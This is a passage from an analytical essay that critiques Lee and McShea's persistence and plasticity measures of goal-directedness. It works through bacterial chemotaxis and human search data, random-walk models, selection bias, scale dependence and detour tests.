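P was above zero even where the subject felt no heat, though it might have been expected to be zero there. Lee and McShea explain that he could see the edge of the plate and tended to turn back before reaching it, toward parts he had not yet searched. Their R accounts for moves that the edge makes impossible, but not for moves that a person chooses to avoid, so they think R is too low and P too high.

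Whether a better measure should remove this effect depends on whether P should measure how well the subject followed the heat or how well he searched for it. He explored new parts of the plate because he was looking for the heat source, so his behaviour was directed at the goal even when he couldn't feel the heat.

For plasticity, the slope was 5.67 with a standard error of 0.79, so Q was 0.176. (The paper's discussion gives 0.181, apparently by mistake, but the difference is much smaller than the uncertainty.) The score is low partly because Lee and McShea counted path length in grid steps but measured starting distance in a straight line, which lowers even a perfect searcher's Q.

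If a perfect searcher always took the fewest possible steps, and the source was equally likely to be under any point except the centre, the slope fitted to all those paths would be 1.26 and Q would be 0.79. Correcting for the grid would raise the subject's score only to about 0.22. The rest of the shortfall comes from his search. He often started too far away to feel the heat, and 507 of his 917 moves began at least four units from the source.

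### Why the scores don't compare the species

The bacteria had a much lower P than the person and a much higher Q. Lee and McShea warn against drawing conclusions about the two species from these results, because goal-directedness depends on both the organism and its surroundings, and both differed here. They point out that a person immersed in a solution of MeAsp would be concerned with drowning, not food. A fair comparison would need two experiments alike in the ways that matter to each species, which would be hard to design.

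The two tasks also had different layouts. The bacteria's goal was a line across the whole width of the channel, so a bacterium that kept moving up the gradient couldn't miss it, while the person had to find one point among 153. The bacteria were in the gradient from the start, but he often had to find it first. Each movement was half a second of swimming for the bacteria and one step on a grid for the person, and these units have no common measure.

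Comparisons within a single setup are safer. The person moved on the same plate under the same rules both near the heat source and far from it, so the difference in P gives some indication of the heat's effect. Lee and McShea suggest similar comparisons between successive generations of floor-sweeping robots or between related species of migrating bird.

### Whether the line was a goal

The heat source was clearly the person's goal, because he was looking for it and stopped when he found it. But nothing in the channel marked the goal line at x = 300, and the bacteria did nothing special when they crossed it.

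Lee and McShea's own figures are evidence that the line at x = 300 wasn't a goal. Bacteria that swam past a goal should tend to return to it, but in the two bands beyond the line, between x = 100 and x = 300, 52 per cent of moves still went toward higher concentrations and so away from the line. Measured toward x = 300, P would be about 0.04 before the line and −0.04 beyond it.

The bacteria's movements are better evidence of a preferred direction than of a destination. This doesn't affect P, which requires the observer to know only which moves go up the gradient. Q also requires a distance, which a preferred direction doesn't provide. One can defend the line as a convenient finishing line that lets the observer measure how directly the bacteria travel, but Q then describes their efficiency over one stretch of the channel, not their ability to reach a goal.

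A real destination might exist further up the gradient. In the simulations by Micali and colleagues, cells collected around a particular high concentration. At that concentration, their receptors had no room for more of the chemical groups that reset them, so cells that swam further lost their sensitivity and ran without tumbling. Random rotation eventually brought them back to where they could sense the gradient. This concentration passes the test that the line failed, because cells return to it from both sides. But it marks the limit of the cells' senses, and few people would say that the cells were trying to reach it. The experiment couldn't check for this effect, because that much MeAsp would harm real bacteria.

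Leucine, another amino acid, may be a better case. *Microfluidic techniques for separation of bacterial cells via taxis* reports that it can attract *E. coli* at low concentrations and repel it at high ones. If so, bacteria in a leucine gradient should move toward some intermediate concentration from either side. An observer could then identify a place from the bacteria's behaviour and measure P and Q toward it.

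### Behaviours that fit well and badly

P and Q work best when the goal is a fixed place that lies outside the system and attracts it, and when the observer knows where that place is. A pigeon flying home to its loft is a good example because the loft doesn't move, the pigeon stops when it gets there, and an experimenter can release the pigeon at many distances from the loft. Several well-known kinds of goal-directed behaviour lack one or more of these features.

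Lee and McShea exclude fleeing, such as a rabbit's escape from a fox. The rabbit may have no particular destination, so there is no starting distance from which to calculate Q. P would be easier to adapt, because the observer could count moves away from the fox as good. Otherwise P would be negative, which Lee and McShea interpret as chance. In *Chemotaxis of Escherichia coli to major hormones and polyamines*, bacteria also fled, moving away from all the hormones tested except adrenaline, which attracted them. An observer who measured P toward the other hormones would wrongly conclude that the bacteria were indifferent to them.

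Moving goals cause a different problem. Suppose a falcon chases a pigeon that flees in a straight line at half the falcon's speed. A falcon that starts 100 metres behind must fly 200 metres to catch it, and one that starts 200 metres behind must fly 400. The slope is 2, so Q is 0.5, although no falcon could have taken a shorter path. The same would happen in Lee and McShea's torpedo example if the ship were sailing away.

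An observer can sometimes subtract a goal's movement from the measurements. *Spatial modulation of individual behaviors enables an ordered structure of diverse phenotypes* studied bacteria that migrated as a group at a steady 3 micrometres per second, and subtracted this speed from each cell's motion to describe how the cell moved relative to the group. This works when the target moves steadily, but it would be much harder to correct for a pigeon that dodges in response to the falcon.

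The system itself also has to stay the same. A rat that learns its way through a maze takes shorter paths on later trials, so a single Q for all its trials wouldn't accurately describe its behaviour either before or after learning. Differences between individuals cause a similar problem. Lee and McShea assumed that all the bacteria responded to MeAsp in about the same way, but a P of 0.04 could equally come from a population in which half the cells had a P of 0.08 and the rest did not respond.

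The calculation also treats every path as independent of the others, though bacteria can affect one another's movement. The Max Planck Institute for Terrestrial Microbiology reports that chemotaxis (movement guided by chemicals) becomes much weaker in dense suspensions, where groups of cells swirl together. *Cell-cell communication enhances bacterial chemotaxis toward external attractants* reports that communication between cells can strengthen chemotaxis. One could still calculate P for a crowd, but it might be quite different from P for a single cell in the same gradient.

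P and Q are hardest to apply to private goals. Someone walking around a library may be looking for a book, a friend or a quiet seat. If an observer assumes the wrong goal, P and Q will accurately measure progress toward a goal the person doesn't have.

### Temperature, hormones and thoughts

Lee and McShea suggest applying P and Q to changes inside an organism, such as in its metabolic rate or the concentration of a hormone, and even to a train of thought, by treating these changes as movement through a state space. Body temperature seems a promising case, since a fall from 40 °C to 39 °C during a fever is clearly a good move.

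Q depends on the scale of the state space, which is a problem because some state spaces have no natural scale. Suppose the goal for a hormone is a level of 1, and an observer records the level each time it doubles or halves. In one run the level starts at 2, rises to 4, and falls through 2 to 1. In another it starts at 8, rises to 16, and falls through 8, 4 and 2 to 1. Six of the eight changes are good, so if R is 0.5, P is also 0.5.

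On the ordinary scale, the starting distances are 1 and 7, and the path lengths are 5 and 23. The slope from zero and Q are therefore:

S = (1 × 5 + 7 × 23) / (1² + 7²) = 166 / 50 = 3.32, so Q = 0.30

On a logarithmic scale, each doubling counts as one unit. The starting distances are then 1 and 3, and the path lengths are 3 and 5:

S = (1 × 3 + 3 × 5) / (1² + 3²) = 18 / 10 = 1.8, so Q = 0.56

The hormone has behaved the same way, but Q has nearly doubled. Q changes only when a new scale stretches some parts of the old one more than others. Switching between Celsius and Fahrenheit multiplies every distance by the same number, so it doesn't affect Q.

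The logarithmic scale also has a biological basis. *Quantitative Modeling of Escherichia coli Chemotactic Motion* describes the sensing of chemicals by *E. coli* as logarithmic, so the bacterium responds to proportional changes in concentration. A sensible rule would be to use whatever scale the system responds to, but following it requires knowledge of the mechanism, and an advantage of the behavioural approach was that an observer didn't need that knowledge.

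P is more robust, though not completely. If the hormone falls from 2 to 0.4, the move is good on the ordinary scale, where its distance from 1 shrinks from 1 to 0.6, but bad on the logarithmic scale, where the distance grows from 1 to about 1.3. With two variables, P also depends on how the observer weighs one against the other. Suppose a house should be at 20 °C and 50 per cent humidity, and it goes from 25 °C and 50 per cent to 24 °C and 54 per cent. The house has moved further from its goal if one point of humidity counts as much as one degree, but closer if it takes ten points to equal one degree.

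For thoughts, it is unclear what the space is. *Foraging in Mind* gives some reason for hope, because it argues that people search their memories much as animals search for food, and that both searches need something like a map. A person trying to remember a name may go through several people from one workplace before turning to old school friends. An observer could try to measure the distance between names by how similar the people are, but different measures of similarity would produce different values of Q, for the same reason that different scales did for the hormone.

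The observer would also have to know where the goal is, which may be possible after someone has remembered the name, but not while a mathematician is still looking for a proof that nobody has found. Physical space avoids most of these difficulties, because a metre is the same length everywhere and in every direction. Outside physical space, P is a reasonable measure for a single variable that seldom overshoots its goal, but Q has little meaning unless there is an independent reason to prefer one scale over another.

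### Other measures of directed movement

Biologists who study movement already had several measures of how direct a path is. The straightness index divides the direct distance between a path's ends by the path's length. It ignores the goal, so a bacterium that swims straight away from its food scores 1. The chemotaxis index instead divides the distance gained toward the attractant by the path's length. If an insect walks 12 centimetres and ends up 6 centimetres closer to its food, its index is 0.5.

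This index has a practical advantage over Q because it doesn't require the path to reach the goal. Lee and McShea could have calculated it for every track in the channel without drawing a line at x = 300. It is also closely related to P, and the two are the same on an open line with steps of equal length, because the distance gained there equals the number of good moves minus the number of bad ones.

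Many bacteria researchers instead use drift velocity, the average speed up the gradient. *A multiscale 3D chemotaxis assay reveals bacterial navigation mechanisms*, for example, reports 2.7 micrometres per second for *E. coli* in a MeAsp gradient. Drift depends partly on how fast the cells swim, so *Motile and Chemotactic Minicells and Minicell-Driven Biohybrids Engineered for Active Cargo Delivery* also reports the chemotactic bias, which is drift divided by swimming speed. A cell that swims at 10 micrometres per second and drifts at 1 has a bias of 0.1.

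Drift has a clear advantage over P because it depends only on where a track begins and ends and how long it lasts, so recording more positions in between makes no difference. But P corrects for walls, grids and other influences on chance movement. It also requires no measure of speed or length, so it can apply to a series of steps on a grid. For bacteria in an open channel, though, P adds little to what biologists could already measure.

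Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, propose a measure with a much wider scope. They define intelligence as efficiency of search and calculate it as:

K = log₁₀ (cost of a blind search / cost of the organism's search)

The cost can be time, energy or anything else the search uses up. A K of 0 means the organism does no better than a random searcher, and each additional unit means it does ten times better. Like P, K compares behaviour with chance, but over the whole search rather than for single moves.

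The first example in "Persistence and plasticity" is an amoeba that crawls 100 micrometres to food by following a chemical gradient. The paper estimates that a random walker would take 15,000 to 20,000 seconds and the amoeba about 100, so K is between 2.2 and 2.3. It acknowledges that another common formula would halve the random walker's time and reduce K by 0.3.

Both formulas assume limits on where the random walker can go, because its average time on an open line would be infinite. The amoeba's time is also questionable, since Chis-Ciure and Levin say elsewhere that the amoeba extends a projection of about 3 micrometres every 15 seconds. If each projection moved it forward by its full length, the journey would take about 500 seconds and K would be about 1.5.

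The second example is far more sensitive to such choices. Barium chloride destroys the head of a planarian, a small flatworm, but within 37 days the worm grows a new head that tolerates the chemical. About 2,700 genes change their activity as it does so. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerance requires the right combination of ten of these genes. They also suppose that a blind search would try every combination, with 100,000 cells each testing one every 30 hours. This would take about 10²⁰ years, so K is about 21.

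Chis-Ciure and Levin call this estimate for the flatworm conservative, but nobody has shown that the worm has to find exactly ten genes, or that its cells search through combinations at all. If the right combination contained five genes, the same calculation would give a K of about 9, which is twelve units lower. Reasonable changes to the assumptions for the amoeba shift K by less than one unit. Chis-Ciure and Levin accept that K is only as good as its model of blind search, and they see an advantage in forcing researchers to state that model openly.

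## Whether persistence and plasticity are two quantities or one

On an open line with steps of equal length, P equals the chemotaxis index, which measures how directly a path leads to the goal. Q also measures directness, so the two scores may be more closely related than their names suggest. Lee and McShea themselves ask whether persistence and plasticity are distinct, because a perfectly directed entity scores high on both and a randomly moving one scores low on both. They answer that the two are partly independent, citing a thought experiment about two people and the contrast between the bacterium and the human.

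### A zigzagger and a daydreamer

The two people pursue the same goal. The zigzagger always has it in mind but goes about it badly, moving in fine zigzags so that nearly every move brings him only slightly closer. The daydreamer seldom thinks about the goal, and most of her moves are small and aimless, but now and then she remembers it and heads straight there. Lee and McShea conclude that he has high persistence and low plasticity, and that she has the reverse.

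For example, suppose both start 10 metres from a long, straight river bank. Each of the zigzagger's steps is 1 metre long and brings him 10 centimetres closer. All 100 of his steps are good, so P is 1, but he walks 100 metres to cover those 10, so Q is 0.1. The daydreamer makes 90 shuffles of 1 centimetre, half toward the river and half away, and 10 strides of 1 metre straight toward it. Of her 100 moves, 55 are good and 45 are bad, so P is 0.1, but she travels 10.9 metres, so Q is 0.92.

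The two formulas therefore measure different things, since P counts moves regardless of their size and Q adds up their lengths. It is less clear that they measure two different properties of a person. If an observer divided the daydreamer's path into 1-centimetre pieces, 1,045 of the 1,090 pieces would be good, and her P would be 0.92, the same as her Q.

The zigzagger's scores also depend on a simplification in P, which ignores how direct each move is. Lee and McShea suggest that a later version could give more weight to more direct moves. Each of his steps might then count for only 0.1, because it makes a tenth of the progress it could, and his P would drop to 0.1, the same as his Q.

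A defender could reply that a simple count of moves measures how often someone works toward a goal, not how efficiently they do it. These do seem to be different things, since an employee can spend all day on a task and do it badly. But the count measures frequency only if each recorded move corresponds to one decision, which might be possible to arrange with a person but isn't with a bacterium filmed every half second.

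### The simplest walk toward a goal

When all the steps have the same length, the difference between P and Q largely disappears. The standard tool for studying this is the random walk, a path in which chance helps decide each step. Codling, Plank and Benhamou (2008), in *Random walk models in biology*, distinguish two kinds of walk that depart from pure chance: biased walks, in which the walker tends to move in a certain direction or toward a target, and correlated walks, in which each step tends to go the same way as the one before.

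The simplest biased walk takes place on the whole numbers, with the goal at 0. At each step the walker moves one place toward the goal with probability p and one place away with probability 1 − p, whatever it did before. In the long run, the share of good moves is p, and since R is 0.5:

P = 2p − 1

For Q, one needs the average length of the path. A good step brings the walker one place closer and a bad step takes it one place further away, so the average progress per step is:

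p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

If p is greater than 0.5, a walker that starts d places away therefore needs d / (2p − 1) steps on average. The slope of path length against starting distance is 1 / (2p − 1), and Q is one divided by that slope:

Q = 2p − 1 = P

For example, if p is 0.75, P is 0.5. A walker that starts 10 places away takes 20 steps on average, so Q is also 0.5. In this model, persistence and plasticity are a single quantity, and an observer can find it by counting good moves or by measuring paths.

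Biologists already use a similar measure, the straightness index. Codling and colleagues cite work by Benhamou showing that it gives an unbiased estimate of how efficiently a walker orients itself toward a goal.

Part of the result holds even if the steps are not independent. A walker that starts d places away and reaches the goal has made d more good moves than bad ones. If its path has L steps, its P is d / L, which is the directness of the path.

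The beetle on the wire had a P of 0.45 and a Q of 0.61, but almost all of that gap came from the choice of average, so it is weak evidence that the two are independent. Q was based on the median path from each distance. Using the means instead gives a slope of 2.19 and a Q of 0.46.

### What can drive P and Q apart

P and Q can still differ on an open line if the steps are unequal, successive moves are correlated, behaviour varies with place or time, or the observer averages or selects the data differently for each score.

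Unequal steps can come from the recording rather than the animal. For the insect whose camera recorded only every third step, P rose from 0.2 to about 0.3, while Q, using means, rose from 0.2 to about 0.38. Q rose more because three steps can add up to a move of either one place or three, and the longer moves are more often good.

Variation over place matters because Lee and McShea calculate P for each region but Q for the whole journey. Suppose a walker's P is 0.5 within 10 places of the goal and 0.1 further out. If it starts 20 places away, it takes about 124 steps on average, so the directness of the whole journey is 20 / 124, or 0.16. Comparing this with the 0.5 near the goal might suggest that the walker was persistent but not plastic. But P calculated from all its moves is also 0.16. The same problem could arise if the walker tired and the observer calculated P only for the first hour.

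Codling and colleagues point out that correlated movement can look like travel in a straight line over a short time and like aimless spreading over a longer one. *When to be discrete* similarly distinguishes the lasting direction that comes from attraction to a place from the short-lived direction that comes from continuing in the same direction as before. A walker that rarely turns may reach a nearby goal in one straight run without having sensed it.

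Continuing in the same direction can also help a walker that does sense the goal. Bailey, Wallis and Codling (2018), in *Navigational efficiency in a biased and correlated random walk model*, studied a model animal that balances outside cues against its tendency to keep going forward. It navigated more efficiently when it gave more weight to going forward than to the cues. The efficiency of a path is therefore a poor measure of how closely an animal attends to its goal.

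### The gap in the bacterial data

The bacteria had a P of about 0.04 in the middle of the channel. In the simplest walk, this would give a slope of 1 / 0.04, or 25, but Lee and McShea found slopes of 1.4 and 2.0 for their two goal lines. They take the combination of low persistence and high plasticity as evidence that the two are partly independent, but the gap between the expected and measured slopes is so large that it needs an explanation before it can support that conclusion.

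Differences in move length are an unlikely explanation. To produce a slope of 1.4 from a P of 0.04 by themselves, they would have to make good moves about five and a half times as long as bad ones. A bacterium's runs last longer when it swims up the gradient, but this increases the number of good half-second moves, not their length.

Correlation probably accounts for some of the gap, because a cell that starts close to the line may cross it in a single run, without tumbling. Bacteria really do swim this way, but the same cell could just as easily have run straight in the other direction.

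Using medians also accounts for some of it. In the simplest walk with a P of 0.04, a walker that starts 10 places from the goal takes 250 steps on average, but half of walkers arrive within about 115. From 2 places away, the mean is 50 steps and the median is only 8. The median can therefore make a weakly directed walker look fairly efficient, especially over short distances.

The remaining explanation is selection. Lee and McShea calculated Q only from tracks that reached the goal line while the camera was following them, but they did not restrict P in this way.

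### How selection makes aimless paths look direct

A small example shows how strong this effect can be, though it does not reconstruct the bacterial data. Suppose walkers with no goal step left or right with equal probability, so P is 0. An observer picks a finishing point, watches each walker for 10 steps, and keeps only the paths that reach that point. There are 1,024 equally likely sequences of 10 steps, so suppose 1,024 walkers start at each distance from the finishing point, one for each sequence.

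| Starting distance (steps) | Walkers that arrive, out of 1,024 | Median path of those that arrive (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 562 | 4 |
| 4 | 232 | 6 |
| 6 | 67 | 8 |
| 8 | 12 | 10 |

Of the 12 walkers that arrive from a distance of 8, four go straight there and eight take 10 steps. They could not have taken longer, because the observer would have stopped watching. The best line from zero through the medians has a slope of:

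S = (2 × 4 + 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 + 8 × 10) / (2² + 4² + 6² + 8²) = 160 / 120 = 1.33

Q is therefore 0.75, although the walkers have no persistence and are not looking for anything. This is slightly higher than the 0.714 that Lee and McShea found for the bacteria.

Q also depends on how long the observer watches. When the same walkers are watched for 20 steps instead of 10, the medians are 4, 10, 14 and 16, the slope is 2.17, and Q falls to 0.46.

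Lee and McShea knew that their selection favoured short distances and short paths. But they wrote that medians resist outliers and that there was "no reason to think" the missing paths would bias the slope systematically. Medians do resist a few extreme values, but they do not correct the bias when the observer has already removed nearly all the long paths, and from a distance of 8 the example loses almost 99 per cent of the walkers. The loss is also greater at longer distances, where it flattens the line most.

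Keeping only successful paths has a stranger consequence. A walker that moves toward the goal on 75 per cent of its steps has a P score of 0.5, and one that moves away on 75 per cent has a P score of −0.5. The second walker will sometimes reach the goal by accident, but the probability of this falls exponentially with the starting distance, as Codling and colleagues explain for a similar model. It is one in nine from 2 places away and one in 81 from 4.

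Yet when it does arrive, its path is on average as long as the other walker's. All successful paths of a given length from a given distance have the same number of good steps and the same number of bad steps. Swapping the probabilities of good and bad steps therefore makes every successful path from that distance rarer by the same factor, so the mix of short and long paths stays the same. Both walkers' successful paths average twice the starting distance, and both walkers have a Q of 0.5. In this model, we can infer the strength of a walker's bias from its completed paths, but not whether the bias is toward the goal or away from it.

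A related mistake can occur even with a method designed to detect goals. Codling and colleagues describe a procedure, also due to Benhamou, that treats the end of an animal's path as its possible goal and examines how the straight-line distance to that point changes along the path. It misclassifies about 30 per cent of merely correlated paths as directed toward a target. Considering several paths together reduces the error.

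### The human scores almost agree

Lee and McShea describe the person searching for heat as having high persistence and low plasticity. His persistence (P) ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 at moderate distances, and his plasticity (Q) was 0.176, which is within that range. His persistence is high and his plasticity low mainly in comparison with the bacterium's, and Lee and McShea themselves warn against making that comparison.

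His scores can also be compared with each other. He made 566 good moves and 351 bad ones, a surplus of 215. In any completed search on a grid, good moves outnumber bad ones by the number of grid steps between the start and the source, so the directness of all his searches together is 215 / 917, or 0.23. P would have the same value if R were 0.5. His Q, corrected for the grid, is about 0.22.

The two figures are therefore almost the same, though this is partly luck, because Q uses medians and the other figure doesn't. The match still suggests that the original difference came from how the formulas treat the grid. Correcting for chance on the grid raised his overall P from 0.23 to about 0.31, while measuring starting distances in a straight line lowered his Q from about 0.22 to 0.18. The difference between P and Q is no reason to think that he was good at one thing and bad at another.

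So the experiments do not support the claim of partial independence. The only remaining support is the thought experiment, which shows that the formulas for P and Q can give different answers when some moves achieve much more than others. It does not show that real organisms vary in two separate ways, which the comparison with intelligence requires.

### Data that would settle the matter

It would help a lot to reanalyse the bacterial tracks from Micali and colleagues, calculating P from only the tracks used for Q. In the 10-step example, P is 0 across all walkers but 0.55 among those that arrive. A similar rise from 0.04 in the bacterial data would mean that selection had produced much of the gap.

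One could also apply the procedure to bacteria that start on the high side of a line and cross it going down the gradient. If their Q were also about 0.7, the score would be little evidence of attraction to MeAsp. One could run the same check on the tracks without a gradient from *Enhanced bacterial chemotaxis in confined microchannels* by drawing an imaginary goal line across them and calculating Q. Any plasticity that appeared would come from the method.

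A better measure would include the bacteria that never reach the line. *Experimental evolution partially restores functionality of bacterial chemotaxis network* does this for drift velocity by averaging over every detected cell and giving longer tracks more weight. For directness, one could divide the total progress up the gradient by the total distance all the cells travelled along it. Alternatively, one could keep the goal line and count an unfinished six-second track as evidence that the cell needed more than six seconds to arrive, much as medical researchers treat patients who leave a trial early.

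None of this would decide whether goal-directedness in general has two components, which requires comparing many individuals in the same setup. Suppose an experimenter released 50 pigeons several times from each of several distances, recorded every flight at the same interval, and included the flights of birds that got lost. If the pigeons with the highest P nearly always had the highest Q, one quantity would be enough to describe them. If some birds consistently scored high on one measure and low on the other, Lee and McShea would have the evidence they need. That evidence would be stronger if some treatment, such as a distraction near the route, lowered one score but not the other.

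Nagel's two signs could be distinct even if P and Q turned out to measure the same thing, because Q doesn't measure alternative routes. To measure those, an experimenter would have to close the rats' usual corridor and count how many rats still reach the food.

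## Whether the measures can tell goal-seeking from stability

P and Q usually give the marble in the bowl a higher score than the bacterium, so they don't reliably separate goal-seeking from mere stability.

### The marble's scores

If the bowl is full of thick syrup, the marble creeps straight to the lowest point and stops there. Every move is good, so P is 1, and the path length equals the starting distance, so Q is also 1. Both scores are higher than any Lee and McShea reported for the bacterium, whose highest were a P of 0.16, in a band they thought unreliable, and a Q of 0.714.

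Disturbing the marble makes no difference. Unlike the toy car with fixed wheels, it heads straight back after every push and still scores 1.

In air the marble swings. Suppose it starts at a distance d from the bottom, and each swing takes it a fraction r as far as the one before. It travels d to the bottom, climbs rd up the other side, comes back the same distance, and so on:

path length = d + 2rd + 2r²d + … = d(1 + r) / (1 − r)

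The slope of path length against starting distance is (1 + r) / (1 − r), so:

Q = (1 − r) / (1 + r)

If each swing is half the size of the last, r is 0.5 and Q is one third. P is also one third if the observer divides the path into small moves of equal length. If the observer instead records the marble's position at equal time intervals, P falls to about 0.14, because the marble spends nearly as long climbing as descending. That is still more than three times the bacterium's usual 0.04. The 0.14 figure assumes that the pull is proportional to distance and the drag to speed.

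These lower scores depend on following the marble until it comes to rest. If the run ends when the marble first reaches the bottom, as in Lee and McShea's model, the path has length d for any r, and both scores return to 1.

Following every system until it stops moving wouldn't help either. A bacterium that reaches the sugar keeps swimming around it for as long as it has energy, so its path would get longer and its Q would approach zero, below the swinging marble's.

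R is 0.5 for the marble only if the observer does not correct for gravity, which sends anything on the side of the bowl downhill. With that correction, R is 1 everywhere on the side and P is undefined. But the same correction for the sugar gradient would reduce the bacterium's P to zero. An observer who corrects for gravity but not for the gradient has already decided that only the gradient attracts something toward a goal.

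High scores can't serve as a test for having a goal, because any minimum low enough to include the bacterium would also include the marble in syrup. A maximum score could exclude the marble, but it would also exclude a missile that flew straight to its target. This doesn't refute Lee and McShea, who don't offer the scores as such a test.

### Iron filings and Romeo

Q leaves out the part of Nagel's plasticity that concerns alternative routes, which an old argument holds to be the most important part. In 1890 the American psychologist William James pointed out that iron filings move towards a magnet much as Romeo moves towards Juliet, by the straightest line available. The two differ when something is in the way. If a card covers the magnet, the filings press against it for ever instead of going around its edge. If a wall separates the lovers, Romeo soon climbs it or finds another way. Romeo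 can change his path to reach the same end, while the filings' path is fixed, so whether they reach the magnet depends on circumstances.

James offered this as a sign of mind, which takes more than having a goal. But some of the cases he discussed involved very little mind. When an experimenter put acid on a headless frog's right knee, the frog wiped it off with its right foot. If the experimenter had amputated that foot, the frog would often use the left one instead.

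The marble seems to belong with the filings. If someone fixes a small cup to the side of the bowl, with its open end facing uphill, a marble that rolls slowly into the cup stays there because nothing pushes it back up the slope and out.

### A detour test

Animal psychologists have used tests of this kind for more than a century. Kabadayi, Bobrowicz and Osvath (2017), in *The detour paradigm in animal cognition*, count at least 127 studies on at least 96 species. In the classic version, an animal can see food through a fence and has to move away from the food to get round the fence.

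To compare very different systems, an experimenter would first watch each one without a barrier to find out where it goes. The experimenter would then block the direct way and leave a gap that the system could reach only by moving away from the goal for a while. Half the runs would have the gap on the left and half on the right, and each run would have a time limit. The result could be corrected for chance in the same way as P:

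detour score = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Here A is the share of runs that reach the goal in time, and C is the share a randomly moving entity would complete in the same space. If 18 of 20 rats reach their food and a random mover would succeed 40 per cent of the time, the score is (0.9 − 0.4) / 0.6 = 0.83. Failed runs lower A, so the score avoids the selection that can inflate Q.

| System | Barrier | Likely result |
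|---|---|---|
| Marble in syrup | A cup on the side of the bowl, open uphill | It stays in the cup |
| Bacterium | A pocket with walls that let the attractant through | It leaves a shallow pocket by chance, but a deep one much less often |
| Simple thermostat | A boiler that has run out of fuel | It keeps switching the boiler on |
| Person | A glass wall with a door at one end | She walks to the door |

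The thermostat needs a different kind of barrier because temperature varies along a line, which leaves no way round a blocked point. The experimenter can instead disable the usual means of reaching the goal. A controller that turned on an electric heater when the boiler failed would pass, as would a body that sweated more when its kidneys stopped removing water. But the result then depends on how much equipment the observer counts as part of the system, since a thermostat and boiler fail alone but pass with a spare heater.

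Some heating systems even move away from their goal temporarily to reach it. When ice forms on the outdoor part of a heat pump, the pump can run in reverse for a few minutes, taking heat out of the house to melt the ice, before it resumes heating. An engineer planned this detour in advance, so it is less flexible than Romeo's, but an observer who recorded only the temperature might not be able to tell the difference.

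### When the barrier itself shows the way

A wall that blocks a chemical as well as a bacterium is a poor barrier for testing goal-seeking. The chemical spreads through the gap and around the wall, so its concentration rises along the open route. The bacterium can then get around the wall by climbing the gradient as usual, without ever moving down it.

Lifeless things can pass such a test. *Electric field assisted motion of a mercury droplet* describes a droplet that crossed a complex maze filled with sulphuric acid. It took the shortest path because the electric potential fell most steeply there. In *Surface Rolling Active Magnetic Emulsions*, oil droplets followed a chemical gradient out of an enclosed space. The chemical could not diffuse through the walls, and the leading droplets took the shortest way out. The review *Droplets* says that a droplet that moves only because of a gradient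 imposed from outside is "closest in kind to a ball rolling down a hill". That seems to describe the mercury too.

The barrier should therefore stop the system but not the influence that draws it. James's card, which magnetism passes through, meets this requirement, as does a wire fence in front of a dog. For bacteria, an experimenter could supply the chemical through a gel that the cells cannot enter. *Bacterial chemotaxis in a microfluidic T-maze reveals strong phenotypic heterogeneity* describes a similar arrangement, in which a gradient forms in a gel beneath a series of T-shaped junctions. At each junction, more than half the *E. coli* turn toward the higher concentration, and the rest turn the other way by chance. But a channel up the gradient is open at every junction, so the maze measures how well the bacteria respond to the chemical, not whether they can find a way round a barrier.

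A marble can also get past a barrier if it has enough energy. If it is released 10 centimetres above the bottom of the bowl and a ridge in its way rises to 4 centimetres, it clears the ridge as long as it loses less than 60 per cent of its energy on the way. It has to climb for part of the way, which may look like a detour. Moving the gap distinguishes the marble from a person, because the person walks to the gap's new position while the marble still crosses the ridge at the same place.

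### Why high persistence can make a detour harder

With a suitable barrier, the detour test may separate the marble from the person, but the bacterium is harder to classify, as a simple model illustrates. Suppose a walker stands at the closed end of a pocket 10 moves deep, with its goal on the other side of the end wall. At each step, it tries to move toward the goal with probability p and moves away with probability 1 − p. If it hits the wall, it stays where it is.

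Let T₀ be the average number of moves it needs to get from the end wall to the next place, and Tₖ the average number needed to get from k places out to k + 1. At the wall it only has to wait for a move away, so T₀ = 1 / (1 − p). Further out, a move toward the goal costs it a place that it has to win back, which gives:

Tₖ = (1 + p × Tₖ₋₁) / (1 − p)

Adding T₀ to T₉ gives the average number of moves the walker needs to reach the mouth of the pocket. P is the walker's persistence in open space.

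| P | Average moves to reach the mouth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 110 |
| 0.04 | 149 |
| 0.5 | about 177,000 |
| 1 | it never gets there |

A walker without memory escapes a trap only by making bad moves, so the more persistent it is, the longer it stays trapped. A bacterium with a P of 0.04 would escape fairly soon, but more slowly than a random mover, so with a time limit, its detour score could fall below zero. Real bacteria swim in runs and may slide along walls, so an experiment could turn out differently. But if the model is roughly right, requiring a positive score would exclude the bacterium, which almost everyone counts as goal-directed.

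Hecht, Levine and colleagues (2011), in *"Self-Assisted" Amoeboid Navigation in Complex Environments*, found a similar conflict in a computer simulation of a crawling cell. Unlike a bacterium, their cell compared the concentration at its front and back. It had no trouble getting round obstacles no larger than itself, because it slid along the surface and pushed out its next protrusion from a part of its edge that was free to move. They then put it in a maze whose walls let the attractant through. With an accurate sense of direction, the cell took the shortest path but easily got stuck in corners, while a less accurate one made it wander more but let it back out of some traps.

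Hecht and colleagues next let the accuracy vary with the steepness of the gradient. In about 250 runs, 29.9 per cent of the cells reached the target and the rest got stuck. In two other mazes every cell got stuck. *Effective Exploration Behavior for Chemical-Sensing Robots* describes the same weakness in a simple chemical-following program, which tends to hover around the first local peak in concentration it finds.

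Hecht and colleagues then made the cell release a repellent as it moved, leaving a trail that works as a simple memory of where it has been. When the cell was stuck, the repellent built up until it outweighed the attractant, and the cell left. This raised its success rate in the first maze to as much as 99 per cent.

This is good evidence that finding alternative routes and heading for the goal are different abilities, which P and Q do not clearly separate. It is also a reason not to use the detour test to decide what has a goal. The cell was drawn to the same target with and without the repellent, so it would be strange to say that the trail gave it a goal.

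### Dogs that fail and streams that pass

Animals that clearly have a goal can fail a detour test. *Detour Behavior of Mice Trained with Transparent, Semitransparent and Opaque Barriers* describes a dog that the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler tested in the early twentieth century. The dog could not get round a small wire fence when food lay directly behind it, but it clearly wanted the food, because it kept pushing against the wire. Kabadayi and colleagues report that many species do better when the barrier is opaque or the food is further away. The usual explanation is that animals tend to move straight toward a visible reward close by, and have to suppress this tendency to go round the barrier.

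A single result is also weak evidence of what a species can do. Köhler's chickens had difficulty with the fence, but later researchers found that chicks could make detours within a few days of hatching. Animals often improve over repeated trials, which is useful for studying learning but makes an average over all the trials hard to interpret. An animal may succeed by accident if it gives up, wanders off and happens to find the way round.

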